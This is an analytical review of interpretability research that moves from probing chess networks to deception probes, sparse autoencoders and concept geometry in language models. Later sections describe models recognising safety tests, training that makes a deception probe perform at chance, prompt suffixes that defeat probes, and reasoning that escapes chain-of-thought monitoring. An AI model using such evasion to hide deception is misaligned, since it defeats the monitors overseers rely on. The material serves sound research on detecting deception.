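In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov and colleagues examined DeepMind's 2024 chess transformer, which has 270 million parameters and plays without search. They argue that its early layers represent chess much as people do, but that its deeper layers become "alien".

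They tested six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, such as control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). Their main method adapts the concept vectors of Schut and colleagues. They also used logistic regression (a linear probe for yes-or-no concepts) and a small neural network that reads all 79 tokens. They probed layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the model's 18.

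Accuracy fell from as much as 85% in the early layers to 50–65% at layer 15. If the two kinds of position are equally common, guessing would score 50%, so some concepts were barely detectable at that layer.

The study then tested the probes on Chess960, where shuffled starting squares make memorised openings useless. Players rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions, 40 for each concept. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions for every concept and every method.

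| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% | 11.2 |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% | 11.1 |
| Advancing the f, g and h pawns | 84.6% | 75.8% | 8.8 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% | 7.1 |
| Advancing the a, b and c pawns | 83.3% | 76.5% | 6.8 |
| Control of the centre | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 |

In the table, the accuracy drops for the concept vectors range from 1.5 to 11.7 points across all three methods and average 7.6. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drops as 10–20%, but only four of the 18 reach ten points, and only ten are at least 10% of the original accuracy.

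The samples are small. If a probe's accuracy on 80 positions is 75%, the margin of error is about 9.5 points, so most of the individual drops could be chance. The overall drop is probably real because all 18 comparisons go the same way, although the methods share the same positions, so the comparisons aren't independent tests. Part of the drop may also be because different people chose and labelled the two sets of positions.

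Lomasov and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the network relies on memorised patterns, but it could also come from the probes, which were trained on ordinary games. Most knight outposts in those games occur on a few squares and with familiar pawn structures. A probe may learn the typical squares instead of the outpost, and it would then fail on Chess960 even if the network represents outposts well. Training the probes on Chess960 would avoid this problem. When Lomasov and colleagues did so, the concept vectors reached only 66–76%, but they had 240 training positions in total, while the smallest training set in the AlphaZero study had more than 50,000. The low score could come from either the network or the lack of data. The network plays much worse at Chess960, so it may well represent these positions less clearly. Checking whether it plays badly in the positions where a probe fails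 would help to show whether the two are linked.

The claim about depth has a similar problem. Some concepts also became harder to probe in AlphaZero's late layers, and McGrath and colleagues suggested that the network may discard information after using it. For example, once the network has computed that a knight move is strong, it doesn't need a separate representation of the outpost that makes the move strong. In that case, the concept is still part of the network's reasoning and hasn't been replaced by an alien one.

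Two of the three probes also read only the last token, which the network uses to estimate how good a move is. By layer 15 that token may hold little besides the estimate, while information about outposts remains on other tokens. The neural probe reads all the tokens and could have found that information, but it scored only 57–67% on standard chess, below the simpler methods. It can copy the logistic regression exactly by giving every token except the last a weight of zero, so its lower scores must come from the training or the small dataset. Its failure in late layers is therefore weak evidence of what the network holds.

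Lomasov and colleagues also don't report probes on the raw board or an untrained network, the two baselines that made the AlphaZero results meaningful. Without them, 85% in layer 2 may only mean that the early layers still contain most of the board and that an outpost is fairly easy to recognise from the position of the pieces. It is therefore unclear whether the early layers "think like humans".

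The study compares layers within one network, so it can't show that a network becomes less human as it gets better at chess. That would require comparing versions of different strength. The AlphaZero checkpoints offer some support for this idea, because material and threats became harder to read from the late layers as training went on.

Results from Leela suggest that people can understand at least some of what late layers contain. In BT4's last layer, one feature marks the destination square of the network's top move, with 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall. Another is active when the position is close to winning. In the other Leela transformer, the late layers put more weight on king safety, a long-familiar idea in chess. These results come from different networks and hand-picked features, so they don't rule out alien concepts in DeepMind's model. But they suggest a simpler explanation,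 that probes for features of the position lose accuracy in late layers because those layers represent the decision more than the position.

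## What chess results show about interpreting general AI models

Researchers use many of the same tools on chess networks and on general AI models, chiefly large language models. The chess studies support four claims to different degrees: networks contain human concepts, probes can find them, networks use them, and people can extract concepts nobody has named. Language models differ from chess networks in several ways, and each difference weakens some of these claims more than others for language models.

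### The case for transfer

The best argument for applying the chess results to language models is that language models should be an easier case. AlphaZero developed representations closely related to material, threats and king safety without seeing a human game, while language models learn from human writing, which is full of human concepts. McGrath was modest about the 2021 study online. He wrote that the team "didn't really do much interpretability" and called the work "more meta-interpretability in a sense", meaning that it tested whether interpretation should be possible in principle.

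*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes the universality hypothesis, which holds that similar networks trained on similar data form similar internal mechanisms. This is the usual reason to expect findings about one network to apply to another, but it doesn't explain why AlphaZero shares concepts with grandmasters, who differ greatly from it in structure and training. The most likely reason is the game itself. Material helps predict the winner, so a good predictor will probably represent it whatever its design. By the same argument, a language model should represent whatever helps it predict text, such as the topic or the writer's mood. It's less clear that predicting text requires one general representation of honesty, so AlphaZero is weaker evidence that language models have one.

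Chess also provides exact labels, which let researchers check a method before they rely on it elsewhere. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, so nobody can say how many a sparse autoencoder missed. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, avoided this problem with a small language model trained on the written moves of 16 million human chess games. It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time without ever seeing a board. They listed 768 facts about the board, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and looked for a feature that matched each fact. The measure of a match was the F1 score,

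F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Leela's feature for a queen's mating threat, with 67.0% precision and 10.0% recall, would have an F1 score of only 0.17. Coverage is the average of the best F1 score for each fact. Board reconstruction measures how well researchers can rebuild whole positions using only features with at least 95% precision.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
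|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, untrained chess model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Best sparse autoencoder, trained chess model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The labels revealed differences that the usual measures missed. Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features scored about equally on the number of active features and on how well the model works with the rebuilt activations, but the larger ones scored higher on the chess measures. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), researchers used chess to compare designs for language models by training models on game transcripts and measuring how closely the activations matched facts about the board.

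Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures apply only to chess and Othello, and that researchers chose the list of facts. A method that fails on chess is probably not ready for language models, and one that works on chess may still fail on language models.

### Jenner's verdict on his own project

Erik Jenner, who worked on the 2024 study of look-ahead in Leela, wrote that the results were scientifically interesting but "only mildly useful for AI safety". The team had found good evidence that the network represents future moves, but they had learned little about how it computes them. He doubted that a vague, high-level understanding of a network would help with safety directly.

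Search matters for safety mainly if a system represents its goal separately from the search, because people could then inspect or replace the goal. Leela could search for good moves without representing the goal of winning. Jenner thought it unlikely that Leela has a search that could serve another goal, although the team didn't look for one.

His verdict covers one project, which he says he chose partly because it seemed fun and would build his skills. He was more positive about one of its methods, which was to keep only puzzles that a much weaker network failed to solve. This immediately made the results clearer. Researchers could similarly study inputs that a large language model handles correctly and a smaller one does not. Schut and colleagues made a similar comparison between two versions of AlphaZero. There is therefore a better case for applying the methods of chess research to general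 models than for applying its findings.

### Labels for beliefs and intentions

In chess, the position determines whether a queen is pinned, so a program can label a million positions with little compute. But the concepts that matter most for the safety of general models often involve beliefs and intentions, which nobody can compute from a transcript.

Deception is the best-studied example. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. All three work at Google DeepMind and drew many of their examples from Google's models.

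A false answer may sometimes be only a reflex. If researchers train a model to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, it probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. A model may also be writing fiction. In one test, the model is told to play a secret service agent who must hide a possible security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with stage directions about its posture and voice, which suggests it was telling a story rather than lying, but its answer would count as dishonest under the test's rules.

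The prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think its belief about its identity may have changed, in which case its false statements would be honest. They don't think instruction following explains the result, because prompts that made the pretence more obvious didn't have the same effect.

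Smith and colleagues explain the difficulty by observing that someone who knows any two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, goals and actions) can often work out the third. In chess, researchers come close to knowing the goals and the actions, because AlphaZero's training rewards only the result of the game and its moves are public. They can therefore reasonably ask what assessment of the position would make a move sensible. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain, and in a conversation the only action is often the statement in dispute.

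This difference mainly weakens the claim that probes can find concepts, because a probe needs labels for both training and scoring. It has little bearing on whether the concepts exist, since a model could represent an intention to deceive even if researchers had no reliable examples of it. Labels were sometimes wrong even in chess. In the 12 positions where AlphaZero's probe disagreed with Stockfish most, Stockfish's label was worse than the network's own assessment. The researchers could confirm this by looking at the board and seeing that White could take a queen, but they would have no such independent check in a disputed case of deception.

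### How well deception probes work

Despite the doubts about labels, researchers have trained many linear probes for deception. They usually report the AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on pairs of identical factual statements. The instructions before one copy told Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight Google model, to pretend to be an honest person, and those before the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The probes learned to tell the copies apart using the model's activations, excluding those for the last five tokens so that the probes couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true. The researchers then tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own answers in richer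 scenarios.

| Probe | AUC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard pair of instructions | 0.689 on average |
| Best single pair, chosen on a few held-out examples | 0.721 on average |
| Best pair for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 on average |
| Trained on examples from the same dataset | At least 0.993 on nine of ten |

The third row is probably too optimistic because the researchers chose each winner using the test results. The best of 23 noisy scores would usually beat the standard probe even if all the probes were equally good. The researchers present the figure as an upper limit. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that knowing the type of deception in advance often helps.

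The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, while the choice among three layers explained 2.7%. A replication on the much larger Llama 3.3 70B gave 71.0% and 5.8%. The standard probe almost perfectly detected one kind of explicitly prompted lie, with an AUC of 0.984, but its AUC was 0.374, worse than guessing, when the model contradicted known facts under pressure.

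In the single-author preprint *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found the same pattern in four Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. Each probe was nearly perfect on the kind of deception it was trained on. The table shows how the probes for the largest model did on the other kinds.

| Trained on | Tested on false answers to factual questions | Tested on deceptive role-play | Tested on answers that contradict the model's own belief |
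|---|---|---|---|
| False answers to factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Deceptive role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Answers that contradict the model's own belief | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 means the probe usually ranks honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Reversing its output would give 0.85, so the direction carries information about the new dataset. But someone using the probe to monitor a model wouldn't know the sign had flipped.

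Kumar also found that 29–41% of the "deceptive" examples in the factual dataset may not contain any deception, because the model answered correctly despite being told to lie. A probe that detected lying should do worse on these examples, but it did about as well. Its AUCs for two models were 0.999 and 0.998 on the correct answers, and 0.998 and 1.000 on the false ones. The simplest explanation is that the probe detects the instruction to deceive. Kumar notes that the results would also fit a probe that detects an intention to deceive, but this dataset can't separate the two because the model received the same instruction whether it answered correctly or falsely.

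### What chess predicted about these probes

Most of these failures also occur with chess probes. A probe for a pinned queen can score well by detecting that an opponent can capture the queen, and a deception probe can score well by detecting an instruction. "Deception" also seems to combine several things, as Stockfish's total score does.

The chess results were a poor guide to how badly the deception probes would fail. Lomasov and colleagues' probes lost only about eight points of accuracy on average in Chess960, while the deception probes fell from near perfect to below chance. The rules of chess may explain part of the difference, because they give a knight outpost the same meaning in standard chess and Chess960. Answering a quiz falsely and staying in character for a story may have little in common beyond being called deception.

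Kumar's results suggest that more varied training data can make probes more robust to style. The largest model's probes fell to chance on answers in the style of a pirate or of Shakespeare. After training on four styles, they reached an average AUC of 0.983 on four others. This doesn't show that the probes detect deception rather than instructions.

Kumar also rejects the idea that deception has a single direction, because a probe limited to the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, reached only 0.61–0.80. This argument is weak because the first principal component can miss a direction that perfectly separates deceptive from honest answers. For example, if one activation ranges from −10 to 10 with the topic, and another is 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, the first principal component follows the topic. The study's ordinary linear probes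 also use one direction each, and they scored at least 0.998. The failures in the table are better evidence against a single direction, since they suggest that different kinds of deception don't share one.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found many directions even for the single task of telling deceptive arguments from honest ones. They repeatedly fitted a probe, removed the direction it used and fitted another. The number of directions encoding deception ranged from 20 in a small Qwen model to nearly 100 in larger ones. Leela showed a milder form of this redundancy, with three layers encoding the bishop's support for the same checkmate.

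Boxo and colleagues also report that probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70–80% accuracy on those above 7 billion. Kumar's probe was almost perfect on a model with only 1 billion, but its task, recognising an instruction to lie, was easier. Probe accuracy may therefore depend more on the task than on the size of the model.

### Sparse features against simple probes

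Linear probes easily outperformed sparse autoencoders in Karvonen and colleagues' comparison. The probes had an advantage because they learn from labels and the autoencoders don't. Still, the result suggests that a sparse dictionary loses some of the information in the activations, and researchers later found a similar result for language.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on sparse autoencoder features with probes on the model's activations, using the same labels for both. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks for text, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and used activations from Gemma 2 9B. For each sparse probe, they fitted a weighted sum of the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five standard methods applied directly to the activations, ranging from logistic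 regression to small neural networks.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse features add anything to the tools researchers already have. A researcher would normally fit several methods, keep the one that does best on validation data and use it on new data. The team compared this procedure with and without sparse probes among the options. With plenty of data, the procedure chose a sparse probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than without sparse probes. This can happen if a sparse probe does best on the validation data partly by luck.

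Sparse features brought no average improvement in tests with as few as two training examples or class shares as uneven as 5% to 95%. They also did no better than logistic regression when up to half of the training labels were wrong. Sparse features might have helped more with such poor data, because a short list of meaningful features leaves less room for accidental patterns. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, for example in language, sparse probes often did worse than logistic regression.

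Other researchers have reported better results for sparse features in classification. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, explains that the findings needn't conflict, because the studies differ in how they combine tokens, choose features and construct baselines. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues found that the apparent advantage of combining sparse features across tokens shrank when ordinary probes could combine tokens too. The survey calls for studies that vary these choices one at a time while keeping the model, data and tuning effort the same.

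Sparse features may still be useful for understanding a network despite these results. The chess players who rated Leela's features without knowing what they were found them much more consistent than single neurons, and a feature can be easy to read even if it is a poor classifier. The chess results therefore gave early evidence that sparse features can be more readable but worse at classification, though neither result shows that a readable dictionary is complete.

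### Concepts that don't lie along a line

The chess results gave much less indication of the shape some concepts take in language models. The methods in the previous sections mostly treat a concept as a straight direction, but *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel, McGrath and colleagues, 2026) shows that many concepts in Llama 3.1 8B lie on curved shapes. The days of the week form a ring, for example, and colours form a bowl-shaped surface.

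Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. Projecting each day onto the direction that points at Monday gives 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Sunday, −0.22 for Wednesday and Saturday, and −0.90 for Thursday and Friday. No single direction separates all the days in order, but two perpendicular directions together give the exact position of every day.

The shapes also affect what the model writes. When Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved the activations from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" ones, the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

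A sparse autoencoder could represent the circle with a small group of features that together span it, or it could give each part of the circle its own feature. Bhalla and colleagues found that real autoencoders mix the two and spread a concept over many overlapping features. This could explain why a label for one feature can be misleading, and why steering a single feature, which pushes the activations off the curve, often works badly. To address this, they propose looking for groups of features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other.

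Lin and colleagues had also suggested that Leela's dictionary splits some concepts across several features. But many board facts, such as "a knight stands on f3", are either true or false, so they are a poor test of curvature. Bhalla and colleagues' finding weakens the claim that linear probes and single features find concepts, but supports the claim that networks contain concepts people recognise.

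### Changing a feature when there is no rulebook

Davis and colleagues could check their edits to the chess GPT against a list of legal moves. The closest equivalent for a language model is the next word.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, predict a feature's effect from the model's parameters alone. Each feature adds a direction to the activations, and the model's last step uses a matrix to turn activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. Multiplying the direction by that matrix shows which words the feature promotes. They call a feature semantic if the words it promotes most are close variants of each other, such as different forms of "frozen", and few other words are affected. By these criteria, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models are semantic, though the figure depends on a cutoff they set by hand. The rest may still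 be useful inside the model, but they don't correspond to a single word.

They then removed 100 semantic features in each of several layers of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. For comparison, they also removed a non-semantic feature of the same size, active at the same place, for each semantic feature. In 88–100% of pairs, removing the semantic feature had the larger effect on the score of its top word. Across tests, the median effect ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and from 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

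This shows that the later layers don't cancel the feature's contribution. The size of the gap is less impressive, because the researchers chose features that point at particular words and then measured those words. Like the piece-removal edits in chess, this experiment tested the simplest kind of concept. No vocabulary or rulebook specifies how a model's answers should change when it becomes slightly less inclined to deceive. The lack of labels therefore weakens the claim that networks use such concepts as much as it weakens the claim that probes can find them.

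Liu and Deng also found a pattern in Llama that agrees with the chess results. Features in early layers mostly detect input words, and features in late layers mostly promote output words. Leela's last layer likewise marks the destination square of its preferred move. This agreement isn't very surprising, because any network has to turn an input into a decision.

### Reasoning outside the network

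The AlphaZero probes examined the network without its search. Smith and colleagues use chess to explain why a similar gap could matter for detecting deception. A program might often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens an attack by another, and an opponent could notice this and plan around it. Yet the program may have no feature for discovered attacks, because the search could find each one separately.

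Similarly, a model's deceptive behaviour could follow a clear pattern without any common internal cause for a probe to detect. This weakens the claim that the concepts people use to describe a system must exist inside its network. Smith and colleagues don't think current language models work like a chess search, but they use the example to show that such a system is possible.

The nearest equivalent to AlphaZero's search in current language models is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Unlike AlphaZero's search, it is readable by people. Smith and colleagues say that the most sophisticated examples of deception they know of still rely on written reasoning, so another model can often catch them by reading the text. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how the model reached its answer, and future models may reason without producing readable text.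 They also warn that a probe trained on labels from the written reasoning might learn to detect only deception that the model has put into words. Boxo and colleagues' probes did better on models trained to reason, at over 90% accuracy, but that alone doesn't show whether the probes detected an intention or the model's description of it.

### Models that can recognise a test

AlphaZero has no model of the people who study it, and its training never rewarded it for hiding concepts such as king safety from a probe. The chess results therefore don't test whether probes work on a system that tries to evade them.

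Unlike chess networks, language models have some information about the researchers who study them. Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the instructions from a widely used honesty test and asked what job their author most likely had. It often answered that the author was an AI safety or machine-learning researcher, but it rarely gave that answer for instructions from real applications. This doesn't show that the model thinks about its examiners unprompted, because the question may have drawn attention to how artificial the instructions were.

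There is also direct evidence that training can defeat a probe. Kumar reports that Gupta and Jenner (2025) rewarded a model for keeping its deceptive output while lowering a probe's score, and the probe then did no better than chance. Bailey and co-workers (2025) found that text added to the end of a prompt could cut the share of cases a probe caught to almost zero. In both experiments, people deliberately optimised against the probe, so the results don't show that models evade probes on their own. Kumar also points out that nobody tested whether a new probe, trained after the evasion, could recover the signal. If it could, the information would still be in the model, but in a different place.

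The possibility that a model could evade probes weakens the claim that probes find concepts, particularly for the uses that matter most to safety. It barely affects the claim that the concepts exist, because a model that hides its intentions from a probe still has to represent them somehow. But a model that worked by search alone, as in the discovered-attack example, might not have to represent them.

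### Naming and extracting unfamiliar concepts

The chess results give the least support to the claim that researchers can extract concepts unknown to people, and that claim also depends most on features of chess that other fields lack.

Schut and colleagues could treat AlphaZero's moves as correct answers, and a grandmaster who doubted a move could check it with an ordinary engine. Their novelty score relied on comparing AlphaZero's games with human ones. A language model learns mostly from human writing, so researchers can't separate what it has learned from what people already know in the same way. The teachability test would be easier to adapt, since it needs only a strong model and a weaker one. But researchers would still have to check that the stronger model is right, even if the weaker one learns to agree with it.

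Work on naming features is further along, though it deals mostly with familiar ideas. Kantamneni and colleagues asked one language model to describe the eight features that a sparse probe relied on, and another to rank the descriptions by relevance to the task. When the task was to recognise the phrase "living room", the feature described as mentions of living rooms ranked first, and one described as materials for scientific experiments ranked last. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUC by 0.024 on test data in a different language from the training data. The same procedure raised the AUC by 0.052 on a task about logical entailment. On a third task, identifying politicians, the researchers concluded that the probe needed all eight features.

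The names therefore contained useful information in two of the three cases. But the test worked because the researchers already knew what the probe was meant to detect, and an unfamiliar concept has no task description to compare with its name. Liu and Deng add that feature descriptions usually come from the text that activates the feature and leave out its effect on the output. Schut and colleagues had the same problem in chess, where any description of a new concept had to use existing ideas.

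Chess results may apply better to scientific models than to chatbots. Bhalla and colleagues mention that researchers have used sparse autoencoders to identify candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetics, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. A biomarker is a measurable sign of a biological state, so experiments can show whether a candidate works, even if no biologist had thought of it. These experiments serve a purpose similar to a chess engine's evaluation, but they take much longer and can test far fewer candidates.
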